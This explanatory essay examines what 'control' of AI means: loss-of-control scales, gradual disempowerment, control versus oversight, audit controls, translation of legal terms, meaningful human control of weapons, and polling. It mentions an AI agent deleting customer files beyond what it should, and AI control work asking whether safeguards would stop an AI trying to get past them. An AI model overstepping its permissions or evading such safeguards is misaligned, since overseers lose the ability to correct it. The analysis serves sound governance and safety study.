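Stix and colleagues suggest using degrees instead. They looked at other industries for help, but found that "loss of control" could refer to a skidding car, a missing radioactive source or leaked personal data. They then reviewed 130 works on the future of AI, which yielded 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough for a cost estimate. From these they derived three degrees:

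- "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. It includes damage below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US national risk assessment.
- "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain.
- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The customer-files case would be a deviation. The scale is meant to combine severity with persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt, but the researchers used the same cost estimate for both, so their graph can't distinguish a brief disaster from a lasting nuisance that costs the same. Even so, an official learns more from "a deviation that cost $2 million" than from "a loss of control".

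### Losing control of society's direction

All these definitions are about losing control of an AI system. People could also lose control of their society even if every AI system in it obeyed its owner. Chin and colleagues find that writing on the subject often focuses on people's inability to constrain AI, rather than the loss of things they care about, such as a reliable food supply. Chin and colleagues try to correct this by defining control in terms that start from people's goals.

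*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the best-known argument about society losing control in this way. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people's interests partly because they could not run without people. Employers need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures last because people make songs and stories and pass them on. If AI can do these jobs better or more cheaply, each company or ministry has a reason to use it, and those that hold back may lose to competitors that use it.

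As institutions come to need people less, people lose ways of influencing them, such as striking or refusing to serve. One institution might normally correct another, as when a government regulates an industry that treats people badly. But a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to side with voters against them, and AI-made media may influence what voters ask for. People could eventually be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", in words that Chin and colleagues quote from the paper.

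This can happen without any machine disobeying anyone. Obedient AI might even speed it up, because employers will more readily replace staff with agents that do what they are told. The public could therefore have less control over where society is heading even as owners gain better control of their AI systems.

The strength of the argument depends mainly on why institutions serve people now. If they do so because they need human labour, replacing that labour removes the reason, but if laws, elections and habits require it, those might survive. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after oil gave its government income that did not depend on most people's wages. But oil did not replace Norway's teachers, officials and soldiers, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day. These examples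 show that institutions can keep serving people who lose one kind of leverage, but they are much weaker evidence that institutions could do so if people lost nearly every kind.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers whether many small losses of personal autonomy could add up across economic and political systems, and calls this possibility "highly speculative". There is little direct evidence for or against it, and the report finds that researchers lack good ways to measure such effects.

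Official texts treat this possibility inconsistently. A footnote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes "active" from "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. The report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control in similar words but explicitly includes "passively ceding control". Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. The EU code's definition would not cover it if people could still direct each model, but the code separately tells companies to consider risks to democratic processes and risks from concentrated power.

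A minister who promises to fund research on loss of control may therefore be promising tests of whether AI agents will shut down. A voter worried about having no say in an automated economy could easily think the promise was about that worry instead.

### Control before the fact, oversight after it

Many rules on AI call for "human oversight" instead of control, often without explaining the difference. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) propose a distinction. They use "control" for operational measures meant to prevent failures, whether put in place before a system runs or applied while it is running. Examples are programmed limits on what an agent can do and a requirement that a person approve each action. They use "oversight" for measures that either belong to policy and governance or are applied afterwards. These detect failures, repair the damage, or give people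 a reason to be more careful next time. Examples are accident reports, appeals against automated decisions, and legal liability.

The proposal builds on research into company boards, which found the same confusion. One definition of control from that research is the capacity "to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Overseeing means watching what others do without doing it oneself, as when a board oversees a factory but doesn't run the machines.

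In the customer-files case, a setting that stopped the agent from deleting anything without approval would have been control. A weekly review of the agent's log would have been oversight, and would have found the deletion up to a week after it happened. Oversight can still be enough if the damage is reversible, as when a bank discovers a fraudulent payment in time to take it back. The weekly review might therefore have been good enough if the files had been backed up, but otherwise it could only have helped to prevent further deletions.

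Manheim and Homewood worry that companies can satisfy a vague requirement without making anything safer. Suppose a rule demands human oversight, and a company has an employee approve an AI agent's deletions. If the agent proposes 600 an hour, the employee has six seconds for each. She will probably approve nearly all of them, and the company can truthfully report that a human approved every deletion. Manheim and Homewood say the person in this situation provides only "a veneer of human oversight". Some systems, such as a car's fuel injection controller, are too fast for any human to supervise. Others are too hard to understand. When a language model changes the code of a complex system, even its developers often cannot tell what the effects will be.

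The same arrangement can also stop working when circumstances change. A self-driving car's safety may depend on somebody inside being able to take over in heavy rain. If the car is carrying only children, nobody can, although the company's paperwork may still list a human as the safeguard.

Manheim and Homewood therefore want companies to document, for each method of supervision, which risk it addresses, when it operates, what people do, what has to be true for it to work, how it could fail, and when someone will review it. They would also require companies to argue that the methods are sufficient or admit that they are not. In their view, outsiders can't otherwise distinguish real precautions from "performative safety-washing".

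The distinction between control and oversight is less clear than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood discuss an automated production line where a human inspector rejects faulty goods at the end. If the line and the inspector are separate systems, she is overseeing production after the fact, but if they form one system, she is part of its controls, because no faulty product leaves the factory. They accept that managers can describe it either way, and mainly ask them to be clear about what the inspection achieves. That seems right, since a regulator who wants to prevent irreversible deletions will learn more by asking whether anyone can stop one in time than by asking whether the company practises control or oversight.

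This usage also reverses the word's earlier meaning. Medieval controllers compared accounts after the money had moved, which would now count as oversight.

### Controls that an auditor can tick off

Accountants and security specialists kept that older meaning and came to speak of "a control" or "controls". In accounting, an internal control is a procedure that gives managers reasonable assurance that the organisation is meeting its objectives, reporting accurately and obeying the law. A common example is a rule that whoever approves a payment may not also make it, which works on the same principle as two officials keeping separate rolls. An auditor checks whether a control is well designed and whether people followed it during the year.

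In cybersecurity, a control is a safeguard. Organisations choose controls from catalogues, and one of the most widely used comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In that catalogue, AC-6, "least privilege", limits users and programs to the access they need for their tasks, and CP-9 requires backups. An "overlay" is a selection from the catalogue that NIST or another body has adapted to a particular technology or situation. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, including one for single AI agents and one for groups of agents working together.

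Either control could have saved the customer files. Under AC-6 the agent might not have had permission to delete them, and under CP-9 the company could have restored them. Neither depends on what the agent was trying to do, so both would also offer some protection against a disobedient agent. Redwood's approach is similar, but Redwood asks whether all the safeguards together would defeat an AI that was trying to get past them, while an auditor with a checklist may only ask whether each one is present. A company could tick off CP-9 while keeping its backups on a server where the agent can delete them too.

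A company can therefore have hundreds of controls and still have very little control. But an outsider can check a list of controls more easily than a general promise. Testing the claim that "the agent cannot delete files without approval" takes an afternoon, whereas "we keep our AI under control" is hard to disprove.

The White House accord on AI relies on this sense of the word. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) accepted deadlines of 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors and announce their plans for the controls, and 31 January 2027 to have "minimum internal standards" for them. The controls are meant to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas"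 and ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House wording reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post).

That wording mixes several kinds of control. Monitoring a model is checking, while keeping it out of systems is restriction. A log of every unexpected access would provide monitoring but would not keep the model out. A model's alignment is also much harder to audit than its access rights.

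The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due at the end of January. If "internal" means that each company writes its own standards, an auditor could confirm that a company had met them without judging whether they were high enough. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord may still be useful if the companies write standards specific enough for auditors and boards to hold them to.

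### What happens in translation

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, is titled "Human oversight" in English, "Contrôle humain" in French and "Menschliche Aufsicht" in German. The three titles are equally valid, as are all official language versions of an EU law.

The French title is a natural choice because *contrôle* still often means checking. A *contrôle technique* is a vehicle inspection, and a *contrôle d'identité* is a police identity check. The German *Aufsicht* means supervision, as in *Aufsichtsrat*, a company's supervisory board. If somebody translates the French title back into English as "human control", an English reader may think the law provides for command over AI systems, when the English version provides for oversight.

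Under the article, the people responsible must be able to check a system, by understanding its limits and watching for malfunctions. They must also be able to command it, by overriding its output and interrupting it with a stop button or something similar. Much of what the Act calls oversight is therefore control by Manheim and Homewood's definitions. Their terms would be harder to translate into French than the Act's were, because *contrôle* would suit their "oversight" at least as well as their "control".

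The EU code of practice is officially available only in English, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, which offers machine translations. A French or German developer therefore has no second official version to consult about what "loss of control" covers in the code.

Chinese policy uses the word *kekong* (可控), literally "can be controlled", whose meaning depends on context. Engineers use it for controllability in roughly Kalman's sense. Financial officials use it to describe risks as manageable. China's 2021 ethical norms for AI use it for something close to command, where people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and AI should always remain under human control.

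In technology policy, *kekong* can also concern who supplies the equipment. The phrase *anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable", appeared in rules that China's banking regulator issued in 2014 on the technology banks should buy, and foreign companies objected that the rules would shut them out. *Zizhu kekong*, roughly "self-reliant and controllable", is more explicit about independence from foreign suppliers. An imported AI system could fail that standard even with a working off switch, because a foreign government might cut off its chips or updates. Operators might also have trouble stopping a system that meets the standard because all its parts are Chinese.

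Translating all of these Chinese phrases as "controllable" loses the distinction between them. An American official who reads that China wants "controllable AI" might think that China agrees about off switches, or that it plans to stop buying American chips. Either reading could be right, depending on the Chinese phrase and the ministry that used it.

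## Meaningful human control of weapons

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for weapons that requires people to keep real influence over the use of force. Campaigners developed it for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses at the United Nations in Geneva. The group's draft *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. A weapon still fits this description if a person has set its parameters, for example by telling it to attack any tank in a certain valley.

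Governments largely agree that people should remain responsible for what these weapons do, but they have argued for years over whether to call for "human control" or "human judgment". In September 2026, they argued over which word should come first.

### How the phrase spread

In March 2013 a British minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The campaign group Article 36 doubted that this promise ruled much out. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence note, which described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step" and said this would be legal if the system assessed the rules of war properly. Since somebody programs such an aircraft and sends it out, a minister could claim that it was under human control. In June 2013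 another minister told Parliament that a person always sets the parameters when defensive weapons run automatically, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013).

Article 36 asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", arguing that setting parameters was not enough. The people planning an attack would need adequate information about the area, the likely effects and why a particular object had become a target. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible would have to answer for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) explained that "meaningful" control required more than pressing a button when prompted by a computer.

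In 2014 countries began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Many of them adopted the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", but often dropped the last three words. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that the shortened phrase could mean control over a weapon system, over its most important functions or over individual attacks. For example, a commander who can recall a drone at any time has control over the weapon, but if it makes 40 attacks before she looks at the screen, she has had no control over any of them.

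The vagueness probably helped the phrase to spread. It was hard to oppose, and a government could endorse meaningful human control without first working out whether its own air defences met the standard. Article 36's *UK government* reports that Britain came to regard a working definition of "human control" as part of "an essential first step" for the formal talks that began in 2017. But Britain's later defence AI strategy used a third term, "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*. Researchers have also applied the original phrase to driverless cars and surgical robots, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre has applied it to superintelligence.

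"Meaningful" is ambiguous too. Article 36 used it to mean that the control must be more than a formality. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) also ties it to ethics and society. In the paper's terms, a drug dealer with a well-trained attack dog has effective control of the dog, but only a police officer with a well-trained police dog has meaningful control. In Article 36's sense, the dealer might have meaningful control too.

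### Judgment or control

The United States has preferred the word "judgment" since 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. The directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A system that shoots down drones over a battlefield may need less human input at the moment of firing than a munition circling over a city.

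American officials also argue that control over a weapon is not the same as carrying out a commander's intent. A 2018 US working paper gives the example of an operator who can control every aspect of a weapon but approves its suggestions by reflex, using hardly any judgment. Conversely, a pilot has less influence over a guided bomb's fall than a gunner has over a machine gun, but the bomb may be much more likely to hit only what the pilot chose.

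One objection is that judgment without control is too weak. Suppose a commander studies a road at six in the morning, decides in good faith that only military lorries will use it, and sends out a weapon to attack large vehicles there. At nine a school bus turns onto the road. Her judgment doesn't protect the children unless she can recall the weapon or has limited how long it may operate. The American position is that commanders remain accountable. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) replies that real accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control. A court could punish the commander for what happened at nine, even though she could no longer prevent it.

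At the March 2026 session, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that many delegations thought this was not enough to protect civilians. Pakistan's delegate later pointed out that care describes how a person behaves, whereas he wanted the capacity to act.

The choice of word could also matter outside the talks. Varella quotes the reported wording of OpenAI's 2026 contract with the US military, under which its AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control". The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons calls for human judgment, so a lawyer might argue that the clause forbids very little unless another rule uses the word "control" or a court treats the two terms as equivalent.

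### How the draft joined the two words

The experts' draft combined the terms instead of choosing between them. In November 2024 the phrase was "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 it was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the draft listed measures that states should take to ensure it:

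- A person within a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations.
- The people using the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.
- Someone can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
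- It operates within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Most of this is control as restriction, like the fence around the bull. Only deactivation clearly gives anyone command after launch.

In September 2026 the Dutch chair changed the phrase to "control and human judgment", removing "human" from before "control". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records an afternoon of debate about the change. Israel welcomed it, arguing that the old phrase suggested ongoing human control while a weapon operates. Britain also supported it and said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military needs. Pakistan objected that only people set a weapon's area or time limit, so omitting "human" before "control" might suggest that a machine could control itself. China considered judgment already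 part of human control. Greece preferred the old wording but could accept the new one because the next sentence stated that humans exercise the control.

More usefully, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A crew may meet this requirement with a torpedo that nobody can recall if they fire it where there are only enemy warships, but not if they fire it into a busy harbour.

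Ireland proposed that people should also remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that nobody could do this in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway took the proposal to mean that people must be able to apply a new judgment whenever the law requires one, not that they must have constant direct control. Some of the disagreement was therefore about what the proposal meant. But Finland later pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack. Norway's explanation doesn't cover what to do if the law requires a new judgment after that point. One answer would be to forbid the launch wherever that is likely, which a navy might find very restrictive.

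The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, with the words in the new order. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the number of countries as 128. According to a United Nations transcript from that day, Türkiye said it understood "control and human judgment" to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "fundamental changes" at the last minute, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

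Even an uncontroversial duty was hard to put into words. One of the deleted paragraphs covered the duty of states not to manufacture weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explains that he removed this paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" for sounding like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had.

### Tracking and tracing

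Philosophers have tried to say what would make human control meaningful, whatever diplomats call it. The best-known account, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), starts from a theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control their actions if whatever produces the actions responds to reasons and is their own. The two philosophers apply this to whole systems of people and machines, and set two conditions:

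1. Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
2. Tracing: at least one person who helped to design or use the system must understand what it can do, and must understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each attack or be able to stop it. Tracking is closer to alignment than to control in the sense of command, because it requires the machine to do what people have good reason to want.

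Whether a weapon satisfies tracking can depend on its surroundings. Suppose a crew fires a missile at an enemy frigate, and the missile homes in on the largest radar echo. In the open ocean, that echo comes from the frigate, and the missile satisfies tracking. In a strait full of ferries, the same missile fails to satisfy it, because it might turn towards a ferry even though everyone involved has a strong reason not to hit one. A missile that recognised ferries and turned away would satisfy tracking in both places, even though the crew would have no more command over it after launch. Tracing depends on whether someone, such as the officer who fires the missile, understands how it selects its target.

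A ship's defensive gun has to work faster than anyone can approve its targets. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last three kilometres in 10 seconds, and the crew needs part of that time to notice it. If the captain switches the gun to automatic in a war zone with no civilian aircraft nearby, it will probably fire only at things she wants it to shoot down, and she can take responsibility for switching it on. If she leaves it on near an airport, it may fire at an airliner. In 2013, Article 36 similarly described the case for such guns as depending on the operator's understanding of the sensor and control over where and for how long the gun runs. But it complained that British policy gave no guidance on how much understanding or control was enough.

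An operator who approves every target without looking resembles the employee who had six seconds to approve each of an AI agent's deletions. The Lieber Institute article describes accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of human targets in Gaza. According to these accounts, operators spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the reported error rate was 10%. At that pace, one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours, and about 100 of them would be mistakes. If the operator would have approved any name on the screen, removing the approval step would make the process faster without changing which targets were approved. The targeting does not respond to the operator's reasons, so the operator adds nothing to tracking.

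Tracing is less clear in this case. The operator may understand very little, but a senior officer who knew the error rate and chose the pace anyway would understand the system well. The system would also respond to that officer's reasons, if he wanted speed. It fails the test only because the reasons of the people it might wrongly kill are relevant too. Applying the account therefore requires a view of which reasons are relevant, and the parties to a war often disagree about that.

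| Case | Article 36's standard | US standard | Tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | Passes if the crew knows enough about the target and the area | Passes if the decision to fire was an informed one | Passes in the open ocean, fails among ferries |
| Automatic defensive gun | Doubtful, because nobody starts each attack | Passes if the captain had good grounds for switching it on | Passes if she understands it and only missiles are likely to approach |
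| Operator who approves without looking | Fails for lack of information | Fails for lack of judgment | Fails tracking, though a senior officer may satisfy tracing |

All three standards give the same result for the operator, the most alarming of these cases. The United States prefers "judgment" and campaigners prefer "meaningful" control partly to rule him out. The standards differ most over the gun, which navies already use and intend to keep.

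### Geneva and Shenzhen, November 2026

On 21 November 2026 the countries in the Geneva talks agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the conference did not decide whether it will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Most countries favoured a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

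An October proposal had been firmer. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a mandate for negotiations leading to a "draft protocol", a new treaty under the convention. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The text's legal force may matter more than its wording. Russia's delegate said in September that human control was important but insisted that states should decide for themselves what form it takes, and a non-binding text would leave them largely free to do that.

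The same month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen, and their governments described the outcome differently. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

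The word "involved" permits nearly everything discussed so far. The captain who switched on the gun was involved, and so was the operator who approved 1,000 targets without looking. Even an officer who approved a list of target types last month could claim to have been involved in today's attack. The word would exclude a weapon that began attacking without any human decision, but few generals want such a weapon.

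"Always under human control" sounds much stricter. If it means that someone can intervene at every moment, it would forbid the homing missile after launch as well as the automatic gun. The Chinese government probably doesn't mean this, because its diplomats had said in September that human control need not be constant. If control can be indirect, a weapon that nobody can recall may qualify as long as somebody limited its mission beforehand, and even the careless operator might count as a controller, because he could have said no. The Chinese wording also covers AI in general, whereas Bessent was talking about military decisions. So it could apply to a hospital's AI system, which the American wording would leave to civilian rules on human oversight.

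Each government could probably accept the other's sentence, as long as it could decide for itself what the sentence meant. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had been more precise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They at least specified the decision, so a country that let a machine make it would plainly be breaking its word.

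### How much of the dispute was about words

If the delegates had to do without the words "control" and "judgment", as in Chalmers's test, they would still agree on a good deal. The experts' text, adopted by consensus, places responsibility on people, not machines. Norway and China, which wanted to keep "human control", agreed with Türkiye that nobody has to supervise a weapon at every moment. Pakistan's delegate said the United States had itself suggested that people should give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control. The argument over the order of the words therefore looks mostly verbal, and Norway was willing to accept either order if the rest of the text was strong enough.

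Agreeing on a definition of "control" would not settle the delegates' disagreements about limits on the area, duration and number of attacks, because these are about what states may do in a war. The ICRC wanted all the measures in the draft to be required, with details that vary by case. Israel wanted them presented as examples to use "where appropriate", and Canada denied that they were cumulative obligations. The chair had removed a limit on the number of attacks from the draft. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to restore it, while Denmark welcomed its removal.

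The term a state prefers is also a poor guide to how much it would restrict weapons. China insisted on "human control" but objected to the limits on duration and area. Russia, too, called human control an important element but saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. Britain accepted the new word order but wanted the text to connect judgment to specific measures of control.

States still had some reason to fight over the word, because they were drafting something that might become law. Norway acknowledged that some delegations saw "human judgment and control" as a sign of a new legal standard. If a future treaty used the phrase, a court might read it as imposing duties that Israel or the United States never meant to accept. Both have argued that existing law is sufficient, so they resisted the word partly to avoid new obligations. But for a state that wants to send weapons to hunt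 over a whole province for a week, a limit on area and duration would be a greater obstacle than the word "human".

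## Control in everyday speech and news reporting

Diplomats negotiate over the word "control" because it may end up in a treaty, but most other people, including many pollsters and journalists, use it without defining it. In everyday talk about AI, having control may mean having a say over one's own life, owning the technology or dominating somebody else, and "out of control" can describe almost anything surprising or fast.

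*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press (AP) report (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also brings up the film "Terminator", in which robots try to kill everybody, and then says of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A reliable off switch at an AI company might prevent the events of the film, but Theusch would still have no say over whether self-driving trucks replace drivers.

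### Four everyday senses

In its most personal sense, control means having a say over one's own life. This is a kind of authority, but over one's own affairs rather than everybody's. A woman whose bank uses AI to assess her loan application lacks this control if she can't ask for a person to do so instead, even if the bank's staff can overrule the AI.

People who ask "who controls AI?" are often asking who owns it or profits from it. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports that 86% of business owners and executives in one study agreed that "full ownership and control" of the AI systems, data and models they use should be a priority. In a May survey of 2,064 American adults by CBS News (2026), 78% thought that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to "give themselves more power". But ownership doesn't guarantee control over what a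 model does, since a company can own every copy of one that ignores its instructions.

"Control" can mean domination, which people object to, as in "a controlling husband". In this sense, more control is worse. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 39.7% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "allow us to control nature in ways that humans shouldn't". These people could, without contradiction, also want every AI system to have a working off switch.

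"Out of control" is the loosest of these expressions, and people also use it for house prices and children's parties. They often use it when something is moving fast, although a driver can be in control of an express train and a pram rolling slowly downhill can be out of control. In the AP report, 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. One woman who doesn't mind the speed says that AI "progresses fast on its own", which someone else might describe as being out of control.

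### Having control and feeling in control

People can feel in control when they aren't, or have control without feeling that they do. Ellen Skinner's *A Guide to Constructs of Control* (1996), a review of more than 100 terms from psychology, distinguishes objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. Objective control depends on a person's actual abilities and circumstances. Subjective control is what the person believes about those abilities and circumstances, and an experience of control is what the person feels while trying to make something happen.

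Skinner also separates the agent, the means and the end. Suppose a patient wants a human doctor, not an AI, to read her scan, and the hospital has an opt-out form. The patient is the agent, the form is the means, and having a human read the scan is the end. She may feel powerless because she can't find the form, or because she doubts that the hospital will act on it. A clearer website would solve only the first problem.

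The psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson measured the gap between actual and perceived control in a 1979 experiment. Students chose whether to press a button, and a green light then came on or stayed off. Their actual control was the difference between how often the light came on after a press and how often it came on without one. If it came on 75% of the time after a press and 25% of the time otherwise, they had 50% control. If it came on 75% of the time either way, they had none. Students who were not depressed tended to overestimate their control when the light came on often whatever they did.

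The "not interested" button on a social media feed could produce the same illusion. A user who presses it and then sees something new may believe she caused the change, even if the feed would have changed anyway. A company that only wanted its customers to feel in control could therefore largely achieve that with a button that has no effect.

The best-known survey questions on control over AI measure beliefs and wishes. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 American adults how much control they thought they had "in whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in your life". Only 13% answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit", while 57% answered "not too much" or "none". Pew then asked how they felt about their control over *how* AI is used in their lives. 61% wanted more, up from 55% in 2024, and 17% were comfortable with what they had (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How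 Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*).

Control over "whether" a person uses AI is different from control over "how" she uses it. Someone whose employer makes her use an AI assistant has no control over whether she uses it, but she may have a good deal over how. Neither question measures how much control people actually have. Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (2025) found that few AI experts claim much control over AI in their own lives either, so unfamiliarity with the technology probably doesn't fully explain people's pessimism.

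### What the polls measured

Other surveys have asked who should have the final say. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who is treated first in a hospital. More would accept AI as an assistant (34% in hiring and 26% in parole decisions). The respondents were an online panel rather than a random sample, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine how it develops. Technology companies came fourth, behind two kinds of scientific organisation and national regulators.

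In the AP report's poll of 2,140 adults, taken from 24 to 28 September 2026, about eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Respondents had to decide for themselves what "human control" meant. Theusch might have been thinking of killer robots, while someone else might have been thinking of a loan officer who can overrule a computer.

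Fortune ran the same AP story, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), under a headline saying that eight in ten "want it kept under human control". The headline doesn't mention the government. A libertarian who wants humans to control AI without government involvement would agree with the headline, but might have told the pollster that the government's role was unimportant.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible, since a person can worry about both dangers but more about one.

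| Survey | What people had to judge | Result | Sense of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Their control over how AI is used in their own lives | 61% want more | A say over one's own life |
| CBS News, May 2026 | Whether AI companies encourage its use to give themselves more power | 78% say yes | Ownership and power |
| Rutgers, July to August 2026 | Whether AI may make certain decisions about people unsupervised | Fewer than 10% say yes | Authority |
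| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | How important it is that the government keeps AI under human control | About 80% say extremely or very | Left to the respondent |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Whether harm by people using AI or by autonomous agents is the greater concern | 52% people, 33% agents | Misuse against loss of command |

These five figures can't be added together or treated as measures of the same attitude. A retired man who rarely uses AI might be comfortable with his own control over it but terrified of rogue agents. His granddaughter might want a way to turn off the AI in her school software but consider robot uprisings silly. If one survey had asked the same people both the Pew and the AP-NORC questions and found 61% and 80%, between 41% and 61% of them would have given both answers. But the two organisations asked different people 15 months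 apart, so even that range can't be calculated from their results.

Identical percentages on different questions make the confusion easier. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 73% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Someone worried about faked videos of politicians could give the second answer without having thought about extinction.

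Prompting also makes a large difference. In 2025, 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI as high, and Pew asked half of the sample to give their main reason in their own words. Of those who rated the risks as high, 17% mentioned human control, or about a tenth of all adults. Pew's coders classed 9% as "AI taking over" and 8% as "no control over AI". Events between the two polls may explain some of the gap between this tenth and AP-NORC's eight in ten, but most people will call human control important if a pollster suggests it. Nearly as many people in the AP-NORC poll called protecting workers important.

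Tougher poll questions make people weigh trade-offs. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each. When pollsters ask voters which worries them more, economic disruption or AI "falling out of human control", voters lean towards economic disruption, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

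### The chatbots that "invented a language"

News reports described AI as out of control long before 2026. In the summer of 2017, newspapers around the world reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots after they invented their own language. Many stories implied that the engineers had panicked.

*Deal or No Deal?* (2017), by Mike Lewis and colleagues, gives a less dramatic account of programs that bargained over books, hats and balls. Each program had its own values for the items and earned points for the value of what it got. The programs first learned to imitate human negotiators and then improved through practice. When both sides of a practice conversation kept learning, their sentences drifted away from normal English. One program, for example, kept repeating "to me". The points depended only on the deal, so the programs earned nothing for keeping their English readable. The researchers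 wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they let only one side keep learning and left the other as it was after learning to imitate humans.

Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, complained publicly about the coverage. He pointed out that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as unplugging an AI, and that if it were, researchers would be "shutting down AI" whenever they stopped a program.

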